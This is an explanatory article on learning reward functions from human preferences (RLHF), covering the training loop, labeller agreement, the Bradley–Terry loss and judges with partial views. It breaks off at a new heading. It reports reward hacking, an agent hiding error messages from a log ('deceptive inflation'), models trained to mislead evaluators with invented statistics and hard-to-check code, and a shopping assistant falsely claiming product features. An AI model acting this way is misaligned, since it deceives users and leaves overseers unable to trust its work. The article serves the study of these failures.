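# Learning reward functions from human preferences for complex language-model tasks: where it becomes hard and why

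## What it means to learn a reward from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on tasks that people can judge but cannot define. In reinforcement learning, the system produces some behaviour, the behaviour receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a video game, the number is the score on the screen. A request to summarise a news article comes with no score, so developers have to build one. They show people several outputs and ask which is best, fit a neural network to the answers so that it can score outputs, and then train the system to raise that score. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They began applying it to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, around 2019. It became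 famous in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

### Why there is no formula for a good answer

A formula for summary quality would have to take an article and a summary and return a number. The best-known attempt, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one a person wrote earlier. It is easy to compute and roughly right, but a summary can share many words with the reference and still get the main fact backwards. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with human ratings. ExtAbsRL, one of the summarisers they tested, had higher ROUGE scores than two others, but people rated its summaries lower than theirs. Böhm and colleagues suspect that length explains this, because longer summaries tend to share more words with the reference but also contain redundant sentences, which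 readers dislike. When they retrained ExtAbsRL on a reward learned from human ratings, readers liked its summaries better.

It is even harder to write down what makes advice to a patient good. That depends on what the patient already knows, fears and can afford, and the right balance between completeness and tact differs from one patient to the next. It becomes clear only weeks later whether the patient recovers, and the advice is one cause among many. Rewards can be hard to specify outside language too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and simple approximations often lead to behaviour that scores well under the formula without doing what the person wanted.

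Developers could do without a score by writing good answers and training the model to imitate them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explained why this falls short: imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless change of synonym, and it pushes the model towards every example in the collection, including the poor ones. In their experiment readers preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. An imitation-only model ten times its size managed 43%. (The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length takes about five points off their figures.)

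Imitation also needs someone who can do the task well, whereas a comparison needs only someone who can recognise the better result. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can take as much work as answering, but that evaluation is easier again if the answer has to come with an explanation.

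Asking labellers which of two texts is better avoids a problem with asking for marks out of ten, which depend on how each person interprets the scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried marks in an early version of their work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Even careful labellers used the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model changed and they got used to its new output.

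### One request, two answers

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two chatbot replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. Reply A acknowledges that this is stressful, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing a point or two for the audience to remember, and resting. Reply B tells the person that they will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Neither reply contains an error, and much of the advice is the same, but many people would have a clear preference.

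The chatbot in this example is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. A *comparison* is a person's judgment that A is better than B. The *reward* is the number that training is designed to raise. Here it comes from a *reward model*, a network that developers fit to many comparisons so that it can score any response, including those nobody has judged. The *intended objective* is what the designers or users really want, perhaps that the person gives a decent talk and feels less alone. The reward model's score is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for that objective.

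*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the comparisons as noisy evidence about a hidden quantity and the reward model as an estimate of that quantity. Making this estimate requires an assumption about how scores relate to judges' choices. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the model predicts that 73% of judges will pick A.

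Reinforcement learning is in one way simpler for a chatbot than for a game. A game player makes thousands of moves, and each changes what happens next. Lambert explains that in the standard language-model setting, the prompt is fixed, the whole response counts as a single action, and the response gets one score when it is complete.

### The training loop

Developers start from a pretrained language model, which they have usually trained further on examples of good answers. Then they run a loop:

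1. They take a set of prompts and draw two or more responses to each from the current policy. Stiennon and colleagues mixed in responses from earlier policies and from human writers.
2. People pick the best response to each prompt.
3. Developers fit the reward model to these choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.
4. An algorithm trains the policy. The policy responds to further prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely.
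5. People judge responses from the new policy, and the loop starts again.

The method saves human effort in the fourth step, which needs no human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human judgements to train reward models that then scored two million responses.

In the fourth step, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\,\Big]$$

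Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that response. The probability of $y$ given $x$ is $\pi(y\mid x)$ under the policy and $\rho(y\mid x)$ under the starting model, before this training began. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

That second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. If a response is as likely as it was at the start, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and the starting model, measured in nats. A limit on this divergence is called a *KL budget*. Ziegler and colleagues gave a budget of 10 nats to a policy that wrote cheerful continuations of stories. At 10 nats, a typical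 response is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model, which over 24 tokens is a factor of about one and a half per token.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their results:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies to the nervous speaker, equally likely at first, with scores of 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives reply A 73% of the time, which is also the share of judges who prefer it. Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy favor the majority's choice more strongly. It gives A 88% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and almost always with $\beta=0.1$, even though about a quarter of the judges preferred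 B. The starting model also matters, because a response that it would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is very high.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their story task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only style. In a test without the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily", which the scoring network used in that test rated highly.

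The penalty can only keep the text fluent, though. In one run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest score while keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had been told to mark sexually explicit text as very bad, so while the researchers slept, the model soon learned to write only such text, in well-formed English.

The last step of the loop is to collect fresh judgements, because the policy changes. Older judgements describe text that the policy may no longer write, so people judge responses from the current version, and these new judgements are called *on-policy*. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the developers of Anthropic's early assistant and of Meta's Llama 2 repeated the process about once a week, with people judging the newest model each time. *Training a Helpful and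 Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowd workers clearly preferred Anthropic's resulting model to one trained on a fixed set of comparisons, though the improvement they saw did not match what the reward models had predicted.

### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano and colleagues built the loop for agents that move rather than write text. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these answers while the agent kept practising. For most experiments, the researchers chose tasks that already had a reward formula, hid the formula from the agent and used it only to check the outcome. A score that stands for the truth in an experiment is called a *gold reward*.

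On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true formula. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each and gave less consistent results. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human judges than with the game's own score. The score rewards only overtaking, but the judges rewarded any progress towards it, so the agent had something to learn from earlier. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

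One failure from this work shows why it matters to keep collecting judgements during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the reward model had learned only part of what winning involves from the early clips.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that the amount of data it needed varied widely with the task. About 5,000 judgements, each choosing the best of four continuations, were enough to teach the model a style. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Using 20,000 judgements did no better, and collecting new judgements during training made little difference.

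On summarization, however, policies trained with 60,000 judgements became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries from the source, though they skipped greetings and other preambles. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit posts. But the first three sentences of the source beat the trained policy's summary 60% of the time on news and 55% on Reddit posts.

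Copying helped keep summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries, 29 made only statements that the article supported, against 19 for an imitation-trained model. But they had not set out to teach copying. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying, and labellers can quickly confirm that a sentence is accurate if they see that it was copied. The policy had raised the score and the labellers were satisfied, so the training had worked by every measure it used. Stiennon and colleagues responded by collecting judgements in large batches and supervising the labellers closely, and got the results described above.

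OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made this a standard method for training assistants. By 2026, Lambert writes, preference training is one stage among several. When a unit test or answer key can determine whether a response is right, developers increasingly use the result as a *verifiable reward*. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with such checks for every prompt and no reward model. Other developers use a *rubric reward*, where a language model grades the response against written criteria. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that favours automatic checks, concedes that they mostly can't assess open-ended helpfulness. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the work the company gives to crowd workers.

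### The difficulties that researchers expected

Leike and colleagues turned the method into a research programme. They proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve and that a policy separately learn how to achieve it. Developers can then examine the objective apart from the behaviour, and can switch to a stronger training algorithm when one appears. The judge also only has to evaluate the outcome, because the algorithm handles *credit assignment*, the hard problem of working out which parts of a long output or series of actions caused the final result.

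The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. In support, Leike and colleagues offered a small proof that a suitable reward function exists. Take every course of behaviour that the user would accept. A function that pays out only for behaviour on that list makes every optimal policy acceptable, provided the list is not empty. They were frank that this settles little in practice, because a real network has to represent the function, learn it from an affordable amount of data and get new cases right. They expected five obstacles:

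- The amount of feedback needed may be unaffordable.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those that people judged.
- The agent may engage in *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended objective. It can exploit an error in the reward model or interfere with the machinery that computes the score.
- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, during training included. There are emails that an assistant should never send.
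- The policy may fail to do what a correct reward model rewards, for instance because it explored too little. Leike and colleagues called this the reward-result gap.

In an Atari experiment, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a new agent against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. This pattern is now known as *over-optimisation*.

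Five years later Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed what had gone wrong since and sorted the problems by the stage at which they arise. They also marked each one as tractable, if better practice could deal with it, or fundamental, if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the line is soft. Some of their entries:

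| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Judges tire, hurry or see only part of the situation | People cannot evaluate difficult work well, and a policy can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | A reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct judgements |
| Policy | Training narrows the range of responses | A policy can fail in deployment even if every training reward was right |
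| Reward model and policy together | Each changes the data on which the other depends | (none listed) |

In one example from the first row, people judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

Leike and colleagues thought that improving the reward model could in principle solve the problem of policies exploiting its errors, but they called the question of whether this would work in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Casper and colleagues later classed the problem as fundamental, and their view is the better guide for anyone training a model today. Improving the reward model can close any particular loophole, but many different reward models fit the same comparisons equally well. These models disagree about responses that nobody has compared,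 and training moves the policy toward those responses.

### What makes a task complex

The robot clips were easy to judge because a contractor could see what mattered on the screen and needed only three to five seconds for each comparison. Leike and colleagues gave a fantasy novel as the opposite case, since a judge would have to read the whole book to give a single verdict. Most requests to a language model fall between these two, and the outputs become harder to judge as they get longer.

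Comparisons also become harder when an answer can be good in several ways. If one summary is more accurate and another is more complete, a labeller who has to pick one must decide how much each quality matters. Ziegler and his co-authors, who had designed the task themselves, agreed on the best of four summaries only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some results are hard to check at all. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The comparisons also describe what an earlier version of the policy wrote, so their *coverage*, meaning how well they represent what the trained policy will write, shrinks as training proceeds.

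Three difficulties follow, and they recur at every stage of the procedure. Credit assignment is hard because a single judgement of a thousand-word answer does not show which sentences led to it. *Sample efficiency*, the improvement gained from a given number of human judgements, is low because judgements of long, debatable answers are slow to collect and unreliable. The gap between the learned reward and the intended objective tends to widen during training because the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

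## Getting human judgements that reflect what is wanted

A reward model can only learn what is in the judgements it trains on. Before training it, developers have to decide what to ask people, which people to ask, and how much of the language model's work to show them. Each decision can make the judgements a worse reflection of the intended objective, and collecting more judgements of the same kind does not fix this.

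### What to ask

Most developers ask people to compare responses. They can also ask people to rate a single response out of five or write down what is wrong with it, or they can infer what people thought of it from their clicks and purchases.

| Format | What one judgement reveals | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two responses is better | Time to read both | How much better, and why |
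| Rating | Roughly how good one response is, on a scale that also covers other prompts | Time to read one, and training in what the marks mean | Whether two people mean the same thing by a 4 |
| Written critique | Which part failed and why | The most time, from someone able to find and describe the fault | A number that training can raise |
| Click or purchase | Whether a real user was pleased or persuaded | Almost nothing | Whether the answer was right, and what everyone else thought |

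A comparison yields at most one bit of information, however much reading went into it. Someone who spends half an hour comparing two long reports gives the reward model no more information than someone who glances at two robot clips. Picking the best of four responses gives a little more, since it shows that the labeler prefers the winner to each of the other three.

Labellers use rating scales differently, as Ziegler and colleagues found, which makes people distrust ratings. Tying the marks to a described standard helps. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals as experts do. Ten safety researchers marked proposals written by a language model, from 1 for typical language-model output to 5 for something a full-time safety researcher might propose. They saw three proposals at a time, all answering the same question, so they could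 directly compare only proposals in the same group, but the marks allowed comparisons across groups too. Keeping only confident judgements with marks at least two points apart left 18 pairs from within a group and 135 from different groups. Other researchers agreed with about four in five of each kind.

Critiques suit long outputs because they show which part is at fault, which an overall judgement does not. However, they are slow to write, and someone has to convert them into a number. Developers can get part of the benefit by writing the criteria down beforehand, as they do for a rubric reward, so that nobody has to write a new critique for each output. Feedback clicks, such as a thumbs-up, come from people with a real need, but they record how the user felt at that moment. Thumbs-up data contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

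Payment also affects the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well people can check a model's work, students judged whether computer programs were correct and said how sure they were. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" paid $2. A student with even odds of being right therefore earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

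### Whom to ask, and how far they agree

If two careful people often disagree about which of two responses is better, the reward model is learning from noise, a real difference in taste, or both. On ordinary language tasks, two people usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers about which summary was better 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons in 2022. Prolific, which recruits paid study participants, tried to predict people's choices between two responses and got 34% of them wrong. Accuracy changed by only about a percentage point when it had a language model make the predictions after reading both responses and the rater's own past reasoning.

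Experts do not necessarily agree more. The judges in TASTE were researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them judged each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks. Baig and colleagues measured how often each person's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair. Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

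Discussion raised agreement only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Such judgements made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, and overall agreement after discussion was 49%. To get labels that other experts would mostly endorse, the team had to set aside four in five judgements, even though each expert had worked on each proposal for about ten minutes. Further filtering, including the two-point gap, left 92 pairs on which other researchers agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

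The recorded discussions also showed why the experts disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Clearer text and more time can prevent misreading, but they cannot settle how much novelty matters. When people differ about that, a single score fitted to their judgements has to favour some of their views over others.

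Low agreement is less damning than it looks if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each of two judges finds it with probability $a$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to 62% accuracy, and agreement of 68% to 80% accuracy. Even the weaker judges would supply some information, which a reward model could recover by averaging over many judges.

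Judges who make the same mistakes are a worse problem, because averaging their verdicts doesn't remove those mistakes, and they agree with each other more than their accuracy warrants. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, one evaluator's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with another's but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked. A reward model trained on those verdicts would also learn the shared mistakes.

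### What the judge cannot see

If the same information is hidden from all the judges, they will share a blind spot. People who rate a chatbot's answer usually do not see the web pages it read or the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of training in that situation. In their model, the policy has access to everything that happens, while the judge sees only part of it, such as a log file, and fills in the rest from a belief about what probably happened.

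Write $s$ for what happened and $O(s)$ for the part the judge sees. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of $s$ by the judge's own standards, and let $B(s'\mid O(s))$ be the probability that the judge gives to $s'$ having happened. The value that the judge expects is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

The judge chooses between two outputs according to these expected values, with Bradley–Terry noise. If the same events always produce the same log, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training therefore finds the policy that maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which Lang and colleagues call $J_{\text{obs}}$, whereas the designers wanted to maximize $J$, the average of $G$.

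Lang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages before they reach the log. In a version with made-up numbers, a working installation is worth 2 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user finds out later and has to work out why. An attempt succeeds half the time, and the log always records a success. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the agent hid a failure and a three-in-four chance that it never tried. The judge therefore values such a log at ¼ × (−2) + ¾ × 0 = −0.5.

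| What the agent does | True average value ($J$) | Average value the judge expects ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = **0** | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = **0.75** |
| Does not try | **0** | **−0.5** |

The agent that hides errors scores 0.75 and the honest one 0.5, although the first agent's work is worth less. This happens because the judge values a silent log at −0.5 and a visible error at −1. A judge who thought a silent log more likely than not to conceal a failure would value it below −1, and the honest agent would win. In simulations of their own version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

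They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if both $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the judge's average overestimate of its results are higher than for the reference policy. In the example, the judge overestimates each hidden failure by 1.5, so the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.75. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything.

A judge's suspicion can also do harm, as a second example shows. The agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the work happened but fills the log with text the user would rather not see. If the judge suspects that the lack of a trace means the agent skipped the job, training favours detailed logging. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the judge underestimates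 the policy's results by less on average, but the true value $J$ is lower. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Whenever partial observation leads training to a policy that is worse than the best one, at least one of these two failures is present. The proof is short. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates a policy's results and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. The two account for the whole gap between appearance and reality:

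$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Its $\bar E^+$ must therefore be larger or its $\bar E^-$ smaller. A larger $\bar E^+$ together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a smaller $\bar E^-$ together with a lower $J$ is overjustification. More data would not change this, since the argument already assumes unlimited comparisons. The argument also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

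If developers knew the judge's beliefs exactly, they could correct for what the judge cannot see by fitting $G$ instead of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong. This method found the best policy in three of them, once by what they consider luck. However, different values of $G$ can produce identical choices. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers cannot learn from any number of comparisons how the user would value the two cases separately. Developers also don't have a complete list of a real judge's beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer. It is usually more practical to show the judge more.

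### How training can mislead the judge

The agents in that analysis are a few lines of arithmetic. Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, with people as judges, and a shortage of time took the place of a missing log. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** A model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes, which is far too little to read it through. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.
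- **Programming.** A model wrote a Python program for a hard algorithmic problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests.

For the reading task, the team trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general chatbot comparisons. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot, the students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team used a substitute reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

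| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Share of wrong verdicts, before → after | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

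Approval rose in all three cases, while the models became hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. When evaluating programs, they spent slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

Training changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder to catch with the usual checks. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence included convincing statistics. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Those tests weren't used in training, but training on two easy tests had been enough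 to produce programs that passed others like them.

A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models improved at the task, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The team also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had spotted flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

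This older result comes from small models of about seven billion parameters each, and today's models make fewer mistakes on such tasks. For programs, developers would now normally run the full set of tests as a verifiable reward. The three-minute limit also made the reading task very hard, and evaluators were wrong on more than two in five verdicts from the start. The finding matters most for work that has no answer key and is judged in a hurry, which includes much of what chatbots do. Later evidence from a different kind of task supports the finding.

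### Judging after the outcome

That evidence comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of advice. A judge can read a whole advice conversation without seeing what happens when the user acts on the advice. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant had the full specifications of three products, and a customer with a particular requirement had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. Liang and colleagues scored the result as −1 if the product did not meet the requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

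They trained assistants on two kinds of comparison. In the ordinary version, a judge chose between two conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, the judge first learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played both the customer and the judge and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. When the assistant learned from immediate judgements, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate judgements claimed that two of the three sets had it, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

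Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in each way. They rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
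| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see almost no difference between the two assistants and would slightly prefer the one that misled its customers. Liang and colleagues note that commercial shopping assistants are rated at that same point, when the conversation ends.

Waiting for real outcomes is often impractical. Judging the two replies to the nervous speaker would mean waiting until the talk was over, and judging medical advice might take months. Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating the outcomes. They argue that an immediate judgement depends on the judge's expectations, which the assistant's own words can inflate. A simulator that never reads the conversation can't be influenced by those words, so even an inaccurate one gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate.

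The argument is sound but incomplete, because the assistant still influences what the user does. If the simulator overrates the results of an action, training will favour advice that leads people to take that action. Simulation was easy in the shop because a table of specifications determined the outcome, but no such table exists for whether a business plan will work. The experiment clearly shows that later judgements can be much better than immediate ones, but it provides less evidence about how to get them when the consequences are uncertain.

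### Helping the judge

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a more general remedy called *recursive reward modelling*. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel could use AI helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. Each helper's work is easier to judge than a novel, so developers can train the helpers by ordinary reward modelling. The person then judges the novel using the helpers' reports. The system trained on those judgements can then help people judge something harder.

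The scheme works only if the helpers' work stays easier to judge than the main task at every level and errors don't build up. Errors can build up because a helper trained on bad judgements will distort the judgements that train the next system. The reading experiment shows how this could begin. If people reward plot summaries for sounding right, they may train a helper to write persuasive but wrong summaries, and everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake. Researchers have tried several forms of AI assistance, including splitting a task into parts, generating tests, writing critiques and staging debates between models. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most of this work had not checked whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors, where judges need it most.

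TASTE is one test of whether current models have the judgement for such a role. It asked models which research proposal the experts preferred in each of the 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with the estimated 77% for human researchers. The other leading models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, and with so few pairs, none of those scores is clearly different from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and improved with more reasoning.

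Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to two biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

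The comparison between models and people has weaknesses. The answer counted as right in each pair is one confident expert's preference, because nobody can yet check which proposal would have led to better research. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion, because the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Another reader asked whether models would do better if they could debate, as the experts had.

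Baig and colleagues also tested models released after Fable 5, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and none matched its score. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If greater general ability brought expert-like judgement with it, the newer models should have scored well above that range.

Models do far better when they can test their ideas than when they have to predict, as in TASTE, what experts would think of an idea that nobody has tried. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine-learning experiments, saw after each one whether their idea had worked, and decided what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, reaching the same score with an estimated 2.3 times less computing for its experiments, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times).

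TASTE measures whether a model can replace the expert, which is more than recursive reward modelling requires of a helper. It does not measure whether experts judge better with a model's help. About a third of the experts' disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or earlier work that one of them did not know. A helper could catch many of these by pointing to the passage or the paper, without judging which proposal was better.

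## Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison gives the order of two responses, but training requires a number for each. Developers look for the numbers that make the judges' recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose a judge reads two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. According to the model, the probability of that choice was

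$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Multiplying these probabilities over all the comparisons gives the probability of the whole dataset. Sums are easier to work with than products, so developers take the logarithm, flip the sign and average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

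Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make this number, the *loss*, as small as possible. A score gap of 2 predicts that 88% of judges will pick the higher-scoring response, against 73% for a gap of 1. When a judge does pick it, the larger gap has the smaller loss (0.13 against 0.31). When a judge picks the other response, the larger gap costs more (2.13 against 1.31). If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the average loss is:

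| A's score minus B's | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | **0.58** |
| 2 | 88% | 0.67 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted share of judges who prefer A equals the real share, so the size of the gap between two scores depends on how divided the judges were, which is not quite the same as how much better A is. A 73% split could mean that A is slightly better, or that A is far better and many of the judges were careless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a refinement that multiplies the gap by each judge's reliability. With a gap of 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 picks A 88% of the time, as if the gap were 2. If the judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the scores stay finite only if there is a penalty on large scores.

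### Fitting the policy without a reward model

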